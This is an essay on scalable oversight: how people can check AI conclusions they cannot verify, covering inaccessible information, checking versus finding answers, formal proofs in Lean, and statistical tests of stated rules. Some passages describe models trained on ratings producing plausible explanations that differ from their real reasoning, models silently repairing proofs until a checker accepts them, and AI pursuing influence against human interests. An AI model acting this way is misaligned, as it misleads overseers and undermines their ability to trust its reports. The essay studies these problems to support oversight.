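# Overseeing AI reasoning when people cannot check the conclusion

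## Conclusions people need but cannot check

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully evaluate unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two meanings of the term. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with limited human attention, and with how to train an AI system to do what its makers intend when people can look at only a little of its work. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were concerned with limited human ability, since AI systems may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Either limit can leave someone with a statement that is perhaps true and very useful, but that they cannot confirm by working through it.

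Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes an imaginary world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. Astronomers there record the planets' positions in the sky over a few hundred days and train a neural network on the records. The network predicts the planets' positions accurately many days ahead. If the astronomers want only positions, they have finished. But they may also want the law behind the motion, and they cannot read it off the network's millions of numerical weights.

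A *conclusion* is any statement that an AI system gives people to use. A *prediction* is a conclusion about one case, such as "Mars will stand at this point in the sky on 3 March", and observing that case will show whether it is true. A *regularity* is a pattern that holds across every case of a kind, such as "Bodies attract each other with a force that falls with the square of the distance". The *overseer* is the person, or person with tools, who must decide whether to accept or reward the AI system's answer. An overseer's *checking capacity* is whatever they can confirm or refute with the time, knowledge, data and tools available. Flint's astronomers can check the prediction about Mars by looking up on 3 March. They cannot check most of what the regularity covers, because it includes bodies and distances they will never observe.

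### What training rewards

Flint describes machine learning as a search through a large space of possible programs for one that scores well under a given scoring procedure. To get a program that tells cats from dogs, people label photographs by hand and score candidate programs by how well they match the labels. With a neural network, the search makes many small adjustments to the weights, each of which reduces the error a little. The labels are the *ground truth*, meaning the correct answers against which error is measured during training. For the planets, the ground truth comes from observing the sky.

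Many tasks have no such list of answers. Nobody can write down the one correct reply to a request for advice, so developers have people rate or compare a model's replies, then train the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. This works tolerably when raters can tell good replies from bad, but even when they can't, training still pushes the model towards replies that look good to them.

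Suppose the astronomers train their network to output, along with each prediction, a description in words of what makes the planets move. To reward the true description, they would need to compare it with the law of gravitation, which they don't know. They can score the predictions for accuracy and the description for brevity and plausibility. Flint points out that this trains the model to give short descriptions that people find plausible, and a model could do that well through a human-predicting policy, stating whatever the evaluator would say or approve. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explainer on the same problem, gives the example of a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream. "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold" sounds like a better reason than "Bob refuses every third day, and today is a third day". A rater who knows little about Bob may well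 reward the cold-day explanation even if the model's calculation follows the three-day cycle.

Scoring the predictions rules out a law that puts Mars in the wrong place, but more than one law can fit the same observations. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, consider an object that circles a fixed centre. Under one candidate law, the inward acceleration falls with the square of the distance, $a = 1/r^2$, and under the other it grows in proportion to distance, $a = r$. At $r = 1$ both give an acceleration of 1, and an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle at the same pace under either law. No recording of that motion, however long or accurate, can distinguish the two laws. If the object instead starts from rest at $r = 2$, the accelerations are 1/4 and 2, so an astronomer who had picked the wrong law from the circular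 record would get the acceleration wrong by a factor of eight. The move from $r = 1$ to $r = 2$ is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases that people fitted a rule or model to and the cases they use it on.

### Producing, understanding, checking and relying

A network might predict the positions of the planets without containing the law that governs their motion. Flint presumed that the network would contain it, because he thought Newtonian mechanics was surely the most compact way to predict positions far ahead. A reader objected under his post that people had models for predicting the positions of stars long before Newton.

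Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment similar to Flint's. They trained a small transformer (109 million parameters), the type of network behind current language models, on ten million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On sequences not used in training, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three of the formulas did not include the distance between the bodies.

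So a system can produce accurate conclusions without understanding, if understanding means grasping the structure behind known cases in a way that carries over to new ones. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes a similar distinction between Kepler, whose ellipses gave the planets' positions to within a small fraction of a degree, and Newton, whose laws also made the movements of moons and comets unsurprising.

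The result of Vafa and colleagues depends on how the network is built. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a network only a planet's two latest positions and found that its internal activity encoded the Newtonian force almost perfectly. A network that received a hundred positions encoded the dimensions of Kepler's ellipse instead, and it made better predictions. Picking the most accurate predictor may therefore fail to find the law. Flint's own remedy, which was to look inside the model and understand how it works, may fail too. Liu and colleagues found the force by testing the network's activity for a match with it, and they acknowledge that this method requires knowing in advance what to look for. The astronomers in Flint's world have no concept of force to test for.

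People can often check a conclusion they could not have produced. An astronomer who could never have calculated where Mars would be can still observe whether the network's prediction was right. People can also check a conclusion without understanding the argument for it. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has announced what it calls the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote over 11 days in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Someone who runs the checker and trusts that the Lean statement expresses the theorem can confirm the result without being able to follow the proof.

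*Justifiably relying* on a conclusion means acting on it with good reason to expect it to be true. People can do this without understanding why the conclusion is true or checking it directly. Navigators could rely on Kepler's ellipses before anybody could explain them. Nobody can check on the evening of 2 March where Mars will be on the 3rd, but a long run of correct predictions is a good reason to rely on the forecast. Producing a conclusion does not by itself justify relying on it. Bowman and colleagues give the example of medical advice from a language model, which has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also much that is inaccurate, dated or debunked. Non-clinicians who want to use the advice need what the paper calls "justified confidence" in it, which the model's fluency does not provide.

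### Why a check can be out of reach

Some conclusions rest on too many steps for a person to check. A reviewer who spends one minute on each step and works eight hours a day can check 480 steps a day. At that rate, an argument of a million steps would take her about eight years, and one bad step might invalidate it. AI agents make this an everyday problem because they carry out long tasks on their own. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists agents outpacing their human reviewers as one reason supervision is hard to scale. There is also little practical experience to draw on. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, and no known literature on extending human review to cover the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research generates.

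In other cases each step is easy, but there is too much to read. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help from a model, four of the five participants scored about 49%. The fifth scored 89%, so people's ability to check evidently varies a good deal. Regularities that a network learns from its training data are much harder to check. The orbital sequences in the experiment by Vafa and colleagues came to 20 billion tokens, the units in which a model processes its data. A person who read five tokens a second without sleeping would need more than 120 years to read them all.

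A check can also require expertise that the overseer lacks. Bowman and colleagues gave participants questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that run up to professional level, and four of the five scored about 57% unaided. An expert could be brought in to check those answers, but checking is harder when nobody has the concept involved. *Introduction to inaccessible information* describes a model whose best account of why Alice is coughing involves exotic nanobots, in a world where people have no concept of such things. The nearest answer in human terms is "Alice is sick", which is true but leaves out everything that matters. A commenter said that examples like this always feel a little like cheating, because the writer has to name the thing that people supposedly cannot name.

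Some conclusions are hard to check because they depend on outcomes that are far off or that nobody will ever observe. A forecast for fifty years ahead can be perfectly clear and still be useless as a training signal today. A claim about what Alice would have done under other conditions can be tested only if someone can create those conditions and run a randomised experiment. Faster tools and more reviewers help people check long arguments and large amounts of data, but they do not make these outcomes observable any sooner.

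### Accessible and inaccessible information

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of this boundary in 2020, in the essay to which Flint was replying. He defined *accessible* information as the smallest set closed under two rules. Under the first, direct checking, X is accessible if people can check it themselves, given other accessible information. Under the second, transfer, Y is accessible if the simplest model that provides some accessible information also provides Y.

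"Closed" means that neither operation leads from inside the set to something outside it, and "smallest" means that the set contains only what the two operations bring in. One can build the set in stages, starting with what people can check outright, such as where Mars is tonight. The second stage adds what those facts allow people to check, such as the length of the Martian year. The third adds whatever else the simplest model of all this gets right, which might include the position of Mars a century from now. The last two stages repeat until nothing new comes in, and everything still outside the set is called inaccessible. Christiano regarded checkability as a matter of degree, but for this definition he counted a claim as checkable if people can test it even once during training.

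His candidates for the two sides of the line come in pairs.

| Accessible | Inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What Alice will say | What Alice is thinking |
| What a financial statement shows | How much money its owner really has |
| How senators will vote | What alliances exist in the senate |
| Whether a machine will break tomorrow | Whether a part has damage that is hard to observe |
| Whether an argument convinces people | Whether the argument is correct |

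In each pair, the inaccessible fact helps explain the accessible one, so a model might learn to represent both. A network that predicts Alice's remarks well may need some internal representation of her thoughts. However, turning that representation into a sentence people can read requires an additional mechanism, and training on her remarks doesn't reward the network for developing one.

Transfer is the less reliable of the two operations. Christiano called it "dicey" and did not know whether long-term predictions are accessible through it. He later clarified that transfer counts only if the model reports Y correctly. This fixes the definition but doesn't help an overseer who cannot check Y, because they have no direct way to tell whether a model has transferred correctly. Information can therefore be accessible in Christiano's sense before anyone can rely on it.

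Christiano argues that conclusions people cannot check matter even when much else is checkable, partly because people care about what is actually happening, and the signs they can check may stop reflecting it. He imagines a company that makes every decision by A/B test, trying two versions of something on different customers and keeping whichever scores better on an easily measured quantity. Such a company would use up every resource it could not measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out, and it would be unable to hire.

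Christiano also argued from competition. AI systems that plan using facts people cannot check should outcompete people who rely on facts they can check, and some of those systems may pursue goals that conflict with human interests. To direct AI towards human flourishing, people need to know how good a position a plan would really leave them in, whereas any long-term goal that rewards gaining influence could create the danger. For example, a system trained on total reward over fifty minutes might come to pursue total reward over the next fifty years. This assumes that training transfers to much longer periods, which Christiano was unsure of when discussing useful predictions. He replied that models may transfer to long horizons in *some* way, even if not in the natural one. The argument is informal, and Christiano said there was a reasonable chance that a solution could exploit one of its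 gaps.

He worried less about cases like planetary motion, because scientific hypotheses are usually extremely simple. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) give some support to this in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a network on 30 years of data for 31 bodies in the solar system, searched for a short formula that reproduced the network's force calculations, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The formula predicted better than the network, and it should hold for galaxies, where the network fails. Flint's astronomers could not have used the method as it stands, because it had Newton's second and third laws of motion built in, but it did produce a one-line formula that anyone can apply to a new case.

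Christiano was much more afraid of the analogue of intuition in AI. An experienced programmer may feel sure that a piece of code will be hard to maintain. If a colleague asks why, she may be able to say little except that the feeling comes from years of work and has usually been right. A large network could hold a vast number of such judgements, many of them valuable, with no short formula behind them to extract.

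## Whether checking an answer is easier than finding it

An overseer who cannot get at a model's reasons may still be able to check its answers. A common argument for optimism about scalable oversight starts from there:

1. Many answers are much easier to check than to find.
2. The answers that people most need from AI systems are of this kind.
3. So people can supervise AI systems abler than themselves, by checking what the systems produce and rewarding only what passes.

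Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, called "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He applied it to alignment research, which he hoped to hand over to AI. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples. A sudoku can take a long time to solve but is trivial to check, and a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

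### Factoring, P and NP

Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The simplest method is to divide by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes fail and then 83 works, so the search takes 23 divisions. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

The gap between checking factors and finding them grows with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, since even the method taught in school needs only about a million single-digit multiplications. Finding the factors by dividing by each prime in turn would take more than $10^{990}$ divisions. Faster methods exist, but none known for ordinary computers would finish in a practical time.

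Computer scientists describe this gap more generally with two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check within the same kind of limit. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 89?" is in NP, and the number 83 is a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve the problem doesn't need the certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but this is unproven, as is the belief that factoring is hard.

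The gap between finding an answer and checking it may also be narrower than experts have assumed. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve one standard NP problem. If the disproof holds, that problem can be solved faster than people thought, though finding a solution could still be far slower than checking one.

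AI systems have already helped to produce answers that are easy to check. A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two different rows match in exactly half their positions. Until August 2026, nobody knew whether one existed. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and two colleagues then found one with help from Claude. A computer can check the grid in seconds by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, regardless of who or what proposed it.

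The analogy to NP only covers tasks with an exact definition of success. "Choose a good refrigerator" has no such definition, so the question of whether it is in NP doesn't apply. Even exactly defined problems can lack short proofs that an answer is correct, which is one reason some researchers have turned to debate between AI systems.

For some problems, checking an answer is harder than finding one. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. An overseer doesn't have to judge every program, though. If an AI system gives her one that halts only if some unsolved conjecture is false, she can reject it and ask for a simpler one. This strategy is good when a checkable answer exists and the system can find it, but it also makes her reject every correct answer she cannot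 confirm.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this kind of optimism rests on a mistaken view of ordinary life. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano believes checking solutions is generally easy in some sense. If it were, people could safely delegate almost anything. But Wentworth expects that if he closely investigated something in his own house, he would usually find it worse than it needed to be, in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought it. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice, and training a model on human ratings similarly does little to correct faults that raters miss.

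One reply is that the household goods show only that checking is hard. To show that checking is *harder than finding*, Wentworth would need a buyer who could build a better refrigerator more easily than she could spot the flaws in the one on sale, and there are few such buyers. I think this reply saves the premise that checking is easier but loses the conclusion that supervision will work, because overseers must be able to complete the check, however much easier it is than the search. Suppose an answer would take a thousand years of expert work to find and a hundred to check. Checking would be ten times easier, but still far beyond any overseer's capacity.

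How serious the hidden faults are also matters. A refrigerator with a badly placed shelf still keeps food cold, so shoppers get by without checking much. An AI system's faults might be similarly minor, or they might determine whether a project succeeds or does harm, and we can't tell which from the refrigerator example.

### Four answers to check

A factorisation passes every test. One multiplication settles the matter, and the overseer needs no trust in whoever supplied the factors.

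A long codebase is harder to check. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike concedes that people would struggle to evaluate an entire codebase written by a language model, since they already miss many bugs in code. But if a second model points out a possible bug, confirming it is much easier than finding it would have been, because a bug has a certificate, such as an input that makes the program fail. There is usually no such certificate for the absence of bugs. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. Wei's website has the same problem, because a visitor can see that the pages load but not whether a stranger could read her messages. The reviewer is also at a disadvantage because the author can stick to constructions she understands, while the reviewer has to deal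 with whatever the author chose.

Suppose an AI system designs a drug and reports that it causes no serious harm in the first ten years of use. Checking this directly takes ten years and a great many patients, however quickly the system designed the drug. If the drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 26% chance of including even one case, and researchers would need about 30,000 patients to raise that chance to 95%. They would also have to distinguish the drug's effects from illnesses the patients would have had anyway. Finding a drug already known to be safe over ten years would be no easier, because that knowledge requires the same evidence, but a regulator who has to decide this year still cannot get that evidence in time.

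A strategic plan may be the hardest of the four to check. For example, if a plan sets out how a government should respond over twenty years to a rival's weapons programme, officials can check its arithmetic, legal claims and account of past events, but not how the rival will react. Because the government can carry out only one plan, nobody will observe what the alternatives would have led to. The officials may also disagree about what would count as success.

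Many answers are almost certainly easier to check than to find, but it is much less certain that the important ones are. This may not even be true of all alignment research, where Leike hoped to rely on it. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of that research seem easier to evaluate than others, and treats this as a central difficulty for automating it.

### From referees to proof assistants

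Mathematics is the clearest case in which checking should be easier than finding, because a proof is supposed to let others check its conclusion. Yet proofs written for people can be extremely hard to check. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of some 300 pages of text and a large body of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations.

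Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he launched the Flyspeck project to write the whole proof in a form that would let a computer check every step. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, and the check confirmed the theorem.

They used *proof assistants*, programs in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. In Lean, now the best known, a small piece of code called the *kernel* checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. For example, a proof may conclude B from "if A then B" and A. The kernel confirms that both premises are already available, that A is identical in both, and that the conclusion is exactly B. It needs no information about what A and B mean. A formal proof with millions of lines is a long series of such steps.

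For most of their history, proof assistants made checking a proof much slower than finding it. The mathematician Floris van Doorn says in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a single page of a textbook proof takes days or even weeks. Mathematicians generally spent that time only when other ways of checking were inadequate. Peter Scholze, for instance, asked the formalisation community in 2020 to check a proof because nobody else knew the field well enough to vouch for it. AI has greatly reduced the time needed. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and then 17 hours to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

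### What people still have to trust

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The location of these zeros bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months.

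Lean accepts the proof, but its kernel might contain a bug. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran the proof through several separately developed checkers. All of them accepted it, one in about 28 minutes and another in just over three, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

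A proof can also depend on a hidden assumption. Lean lets authors add *axioms*, statements that the kernel accepts without proof, so anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by adding it as an axiom. Sutherland found that Alpöge's proof uses only the three axioms that Lean users normally accept.

The last step is to confirm that the formal statement is the right one. People can check this themselves, because the statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines. It comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics whose definitions many people have used and inspected. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University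 of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. People now have very good reason to believe the theorem, although nobody, including Alpöge, fully understands the proof yet. By early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award him its $1 million prize.

### When the formal and informal versions differ

A kernel cannot detect that a formal statement differs from what its author meant. Suppose someone formalises Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement is now trivial, because any even number $n$ equals $1 + (n - 1)$ and both of those are odd. Lean would accept a short proof, and a reader who trusted the name "prime" would think that Goldbach's conjecture was settled. Two safeguards are to use definitions from a library like Mathlib and to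 derive familiar consequences from the formal statement. Sutherland did something similar to the second when he used Alpöge's proof to prove other statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

Sometimes the statement is right but the formal proof differs from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true claim, that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factorises the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which at $x = 0$ gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean's acceptance showed that the claim was true, but not whether the written proof was sound. The procedure encourages such repairs because the model keeps revising until Lean accepts something.

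Bastounis and his co-authors found the same thing on a much larger scale in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper states that bounds on $m + 4$ derivatives of one function are enough to bound $m$ derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem requires $m + 5$, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code has a different bound from the paper and a different argument for it. Bastounis and his co-authors accept that the Lean code proves the final theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean code gives no reason to trust it. OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs.

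### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims to solve one of the seven Millennium problems by proving that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it.

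There is also some disagreement about what the result solves. The breakdown occurs in a fluid under an external force, and Liu says this is not the unforced Millennium problem. But the Clay Institute's official problem description allows a suitably smooth force in a proof of breakdown, so the result may still qualify. Liu also reports a dispute over whether OpenAI's formal statement captures the informal one. A Lean certificate cannot resolve either question, because both are about which statement people wanted proved.

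On the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster also posted a proof of breakdown without a force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. When Liu wrote later that month, nobody had independently checked the proof, and its numerical part was still unreleased.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. An internal model had produced them from about 4,000 attempted problems. By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the release raw research data and acknowledged that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

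Within a day of publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised fourteen more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that the company found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. Liu reports that an AI checking tool developed by his own group later found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints listed in his comparison. A mistake in a proof doesn't always invalidate the main result, so these figures don't give an error rate for the theorems. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the proofs that lack Lean verification.

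People have been slow to confirm the rest. Soon after the release, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the 372 families for new mathematical techniques and left their validity for later study.

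The October release therefore supports both sides of the argument. When a result has a Lean proof and the statement is right, mathematicians can accept it in hours, where referees might have taken years. Without a Lean proof, a model can write proofs much faster than experts can read them. OpenAI also says that its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, but people who haven't seen the 1,147-page proof can't check it, and the company is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

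### Claims that no proof can settle

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. In pure mathematics the premises are agreed axioms and definitions, but claims about the world need premises about the world. One can prove from Newton's laws that a planet orbiting the sun with no other bodies nearby moves in an ellipse, and a proof checker such as Lean can check the proof. But no proof can show that Newton's laws describe gravity correctly. A forecast of where Mars will be on 3 March can also be a theorem, given the law of gravitation and the present positions and masses of the planets. The forecast will still be wrong if there is an undiscovered body nearby, even though the theorem is true.

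Likewise, someone could prove that the drug causes no late harm if the body handles it in certain ways, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the body does so. Formal proof also cannot show which of the two laws that Yuan and Liu compared is true. Lean could certify the same circular orbit under either law, and only an observation at another distance would distinguish them.

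## Testing a stated rule on new cases

People can compare a claim about the world with observations even if they don't understand why it should be true. Suppose an AI system studies a water company's maintenance records and gives the engineers this rule: "A pump will fail within 60 days if it draws at least 4% more current on a cold start than it did a month earlier. Otherwise it will not." This is a *stated rule*, a regularity written in words, formulas or code so that someone else can apply it to new cases. Although nobody at the company knows why the current should matter, the engineers can apply the rule to other pumps whose later history they know and count how often it is wrong. Those pumps are *held-out cases*, cases with known outcomes that nobody used to find the rule or train the model.

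### What makes a rule testable

Different readers have to apply the rule the same way. If one engineer counts any start on a winter morning as cold, and another counts only a start after eight hours' rest, they are testing two rules. The company can measure the problem by having both engineers apply the rule separately to the same pumps. Since the rule gives a yes or no for every pump, exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the pumps, at least one of them is wrong on 5% or more, however good the idea behind the rule. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (Liu, Yu and He, 2024) similarly defines a valid hypothesis as text that determines, for any example, whether it belongs to a given class.

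The rule also has to exclude some outcomes. No record could count against "A pump with a rising current may fail", because it is true whether or not the pump fails. Under the engineers' rule, a pump whose current has risen by 5% must fail within 60 days, so one that lasts longer counts against the rule. The rule's accuracy also has to be compared with that of a simple guess. If only 2% of pumps fail in any 60 days, predicting that no pump will fail is right 98% of the time.

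Finally, the engineers have to settle the rule before they test it. If they find that a threshold of 4% does badly and change it to 5%, they can't test the new rule on the same records, because they used those records to choose it. The same goes for any exception they add afterwards, such as "except pumps with new bearings". The simplest safeguard is to write down the rule and all its definitions before anyone looks at the outcomes.

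### No errors in 300 cases

Suppose the engineers try the rule on 300 pumps and it is right every time. Let $p$ be its true error rate, the share of all relevant pumps on which it would be wrong. The chance that it is right on one randomly chosen pump is $1-p$, so the chance that it is right on 300 independently chosen pumps is $(1-p)^{300}$. If $p$ is 1%, this comes to

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

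A rule that is wrong at least 1% of the time would therefore pass the test less than 5% of the time. When a rule passes, statisticians say that its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on how likely the rule was to be good before the test. For other numbers of cases, the 95% confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases.

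The calculation assumes that the engineers chose the pumps at random from the population they will apply the rule to. If all 300 stand in one building with an unusually steady power supply, the result is weak evidence about pumps elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the failure records are correct and that the engineers fixed the rule in advance.

### The margin on 1,000 cases

Most rules make some errors. Suppose the engineers try theirs on 1,000 randomly chosen pumps and it is wrong on 80, an observed error rate of 8%. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far the true rate is likely to be from the observed one.

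Let $X_i$ be 1 if the rule is wrong on pump $i$ and 0 if it is right. Let $\bar X$ be the observed error rate over $n$ pumps and $\mu$ the true rate. The derivation starts from a simple fact: a positive quantity reaches $k$ times its average with probability at most $1/k$. Applying this to $e^{s\sum (X_i-\mu)}$, where $s$ is any positive number, gives

$$P(\bar X-\mu \ge t) \le e^{-snt}\,E\!\left[e^{s\sum (X_i-\mu)}\right].$$

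Because the pumps are independent, the average on the right is a product of $n$ averages, one for each pump. Hoeffding proved that each of these is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ when the scores lie between 0 and 1. The whole bound is then $e^{n(s^2/8-st)}$, which is smallest at $s=4t$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. The same argument covers an observed rate that is too low, so the chance of missing by $t$ or more in either direction is at most twice that:

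$$P(|\bar X-\mu| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $n=1{,}000$ gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.043.$$

So the true error rate is within about 4 percentage points of the observed 8%, again with 95% confidence. This margin is wide because the inequality has to hold for any true rate. A standard approximation that uses the observed 8% gives a margin of about 1.7 points.

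### Picking the best of a million rules

These figures are for one rule, but an AI system may try many rules and report the one that does best. If half the pumps fail and a million rules guess at random whether each pump will fail, every rule has a true accuracy of 50%. On 1,000 cases, the highest score will probably be about 58%.

The penalty for this kind of selection follows from the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any of a million rules has an observed error rate at least $t$ away from its true one is therefore at most a million times the earlier bound. Setting this to 0.05 gives

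$$10^6 \times 2e^{-2{,}000t^2}=0.05, \qquad t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4\times 10^7)}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.094.$$

The margin is now about 9 points instead of 4, and it covers whichever rule the system picks. The rules can be similar to any degree, but the list of candidates has to be complete before anyone uses the 1,000 outcomes. The margin grows slowly as the list gets longer, and a trillion candidates would raise it to only about 12.5 points. With a million candidates, 4,745 cases would be enough to bring it back to 4.3 points.

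A perfect score is also weaker evidence when the system chose the rule for that score from many candidates. If one rule, tested alone, makes no errors in 300 cases, the upper limit on its error rate is just under 1%, but that limit rises to about 5.4% if the system chose the rule from a million candidates.

If the overseer does not know how many rules the system tried, they can instead count every rule the system could have stated. If the rule has to fit in 100 characters from a set of 64, there are $64^{100}$ possibilities. The margin is then about 46 points on 1,000 cases, which is almost useless, and under 5 points on 100,000 cases. The overseer needs fewer cases if they collect fresh ones after the system has committed to one rule. The margin for a single rule then applies, however many rules the system tried.

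### Rival rules that fit the same cases

All these figures concern cases like the ones in the test. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why success on those cases may not carry over to different ones. He invented the word "grue", which we can define with a cut-off at the end of 2030. An object is grue if someone examines it before the cut-off and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" fit the same observations. For an emerald first examined in 2031, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

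Testing on more held-out emeralds from before 2031 will not distinguish the two rules, because both get all of them right, whether there are 300 or 3 million. The result is correct for both rules because it only concerns emeralds from that period. The two laws of attraction that produce the same circular orbit pose the same problem, except that they differ at a new distance rather than a new date.

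Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts from, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a reason to reject it. An object is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before the cut-off, or if it is green and nobody does. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the cut-off, and otherwise bleen". Goodman favoured "green" because it has a long history of use in successful predictions and "grue" has none. Human judgements of plausibility also favour "green", but an AI system may state its rules in terms that people have never used.

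The problem also arises without invented words. If every pump in the company's records came from one manufacturer, the rules "a 4% rise means failure" and "a 4% rise means failure in pumps from this manufacturer" fit the records equally well. The difference will matter when the company buys pumps from another manufacturer.

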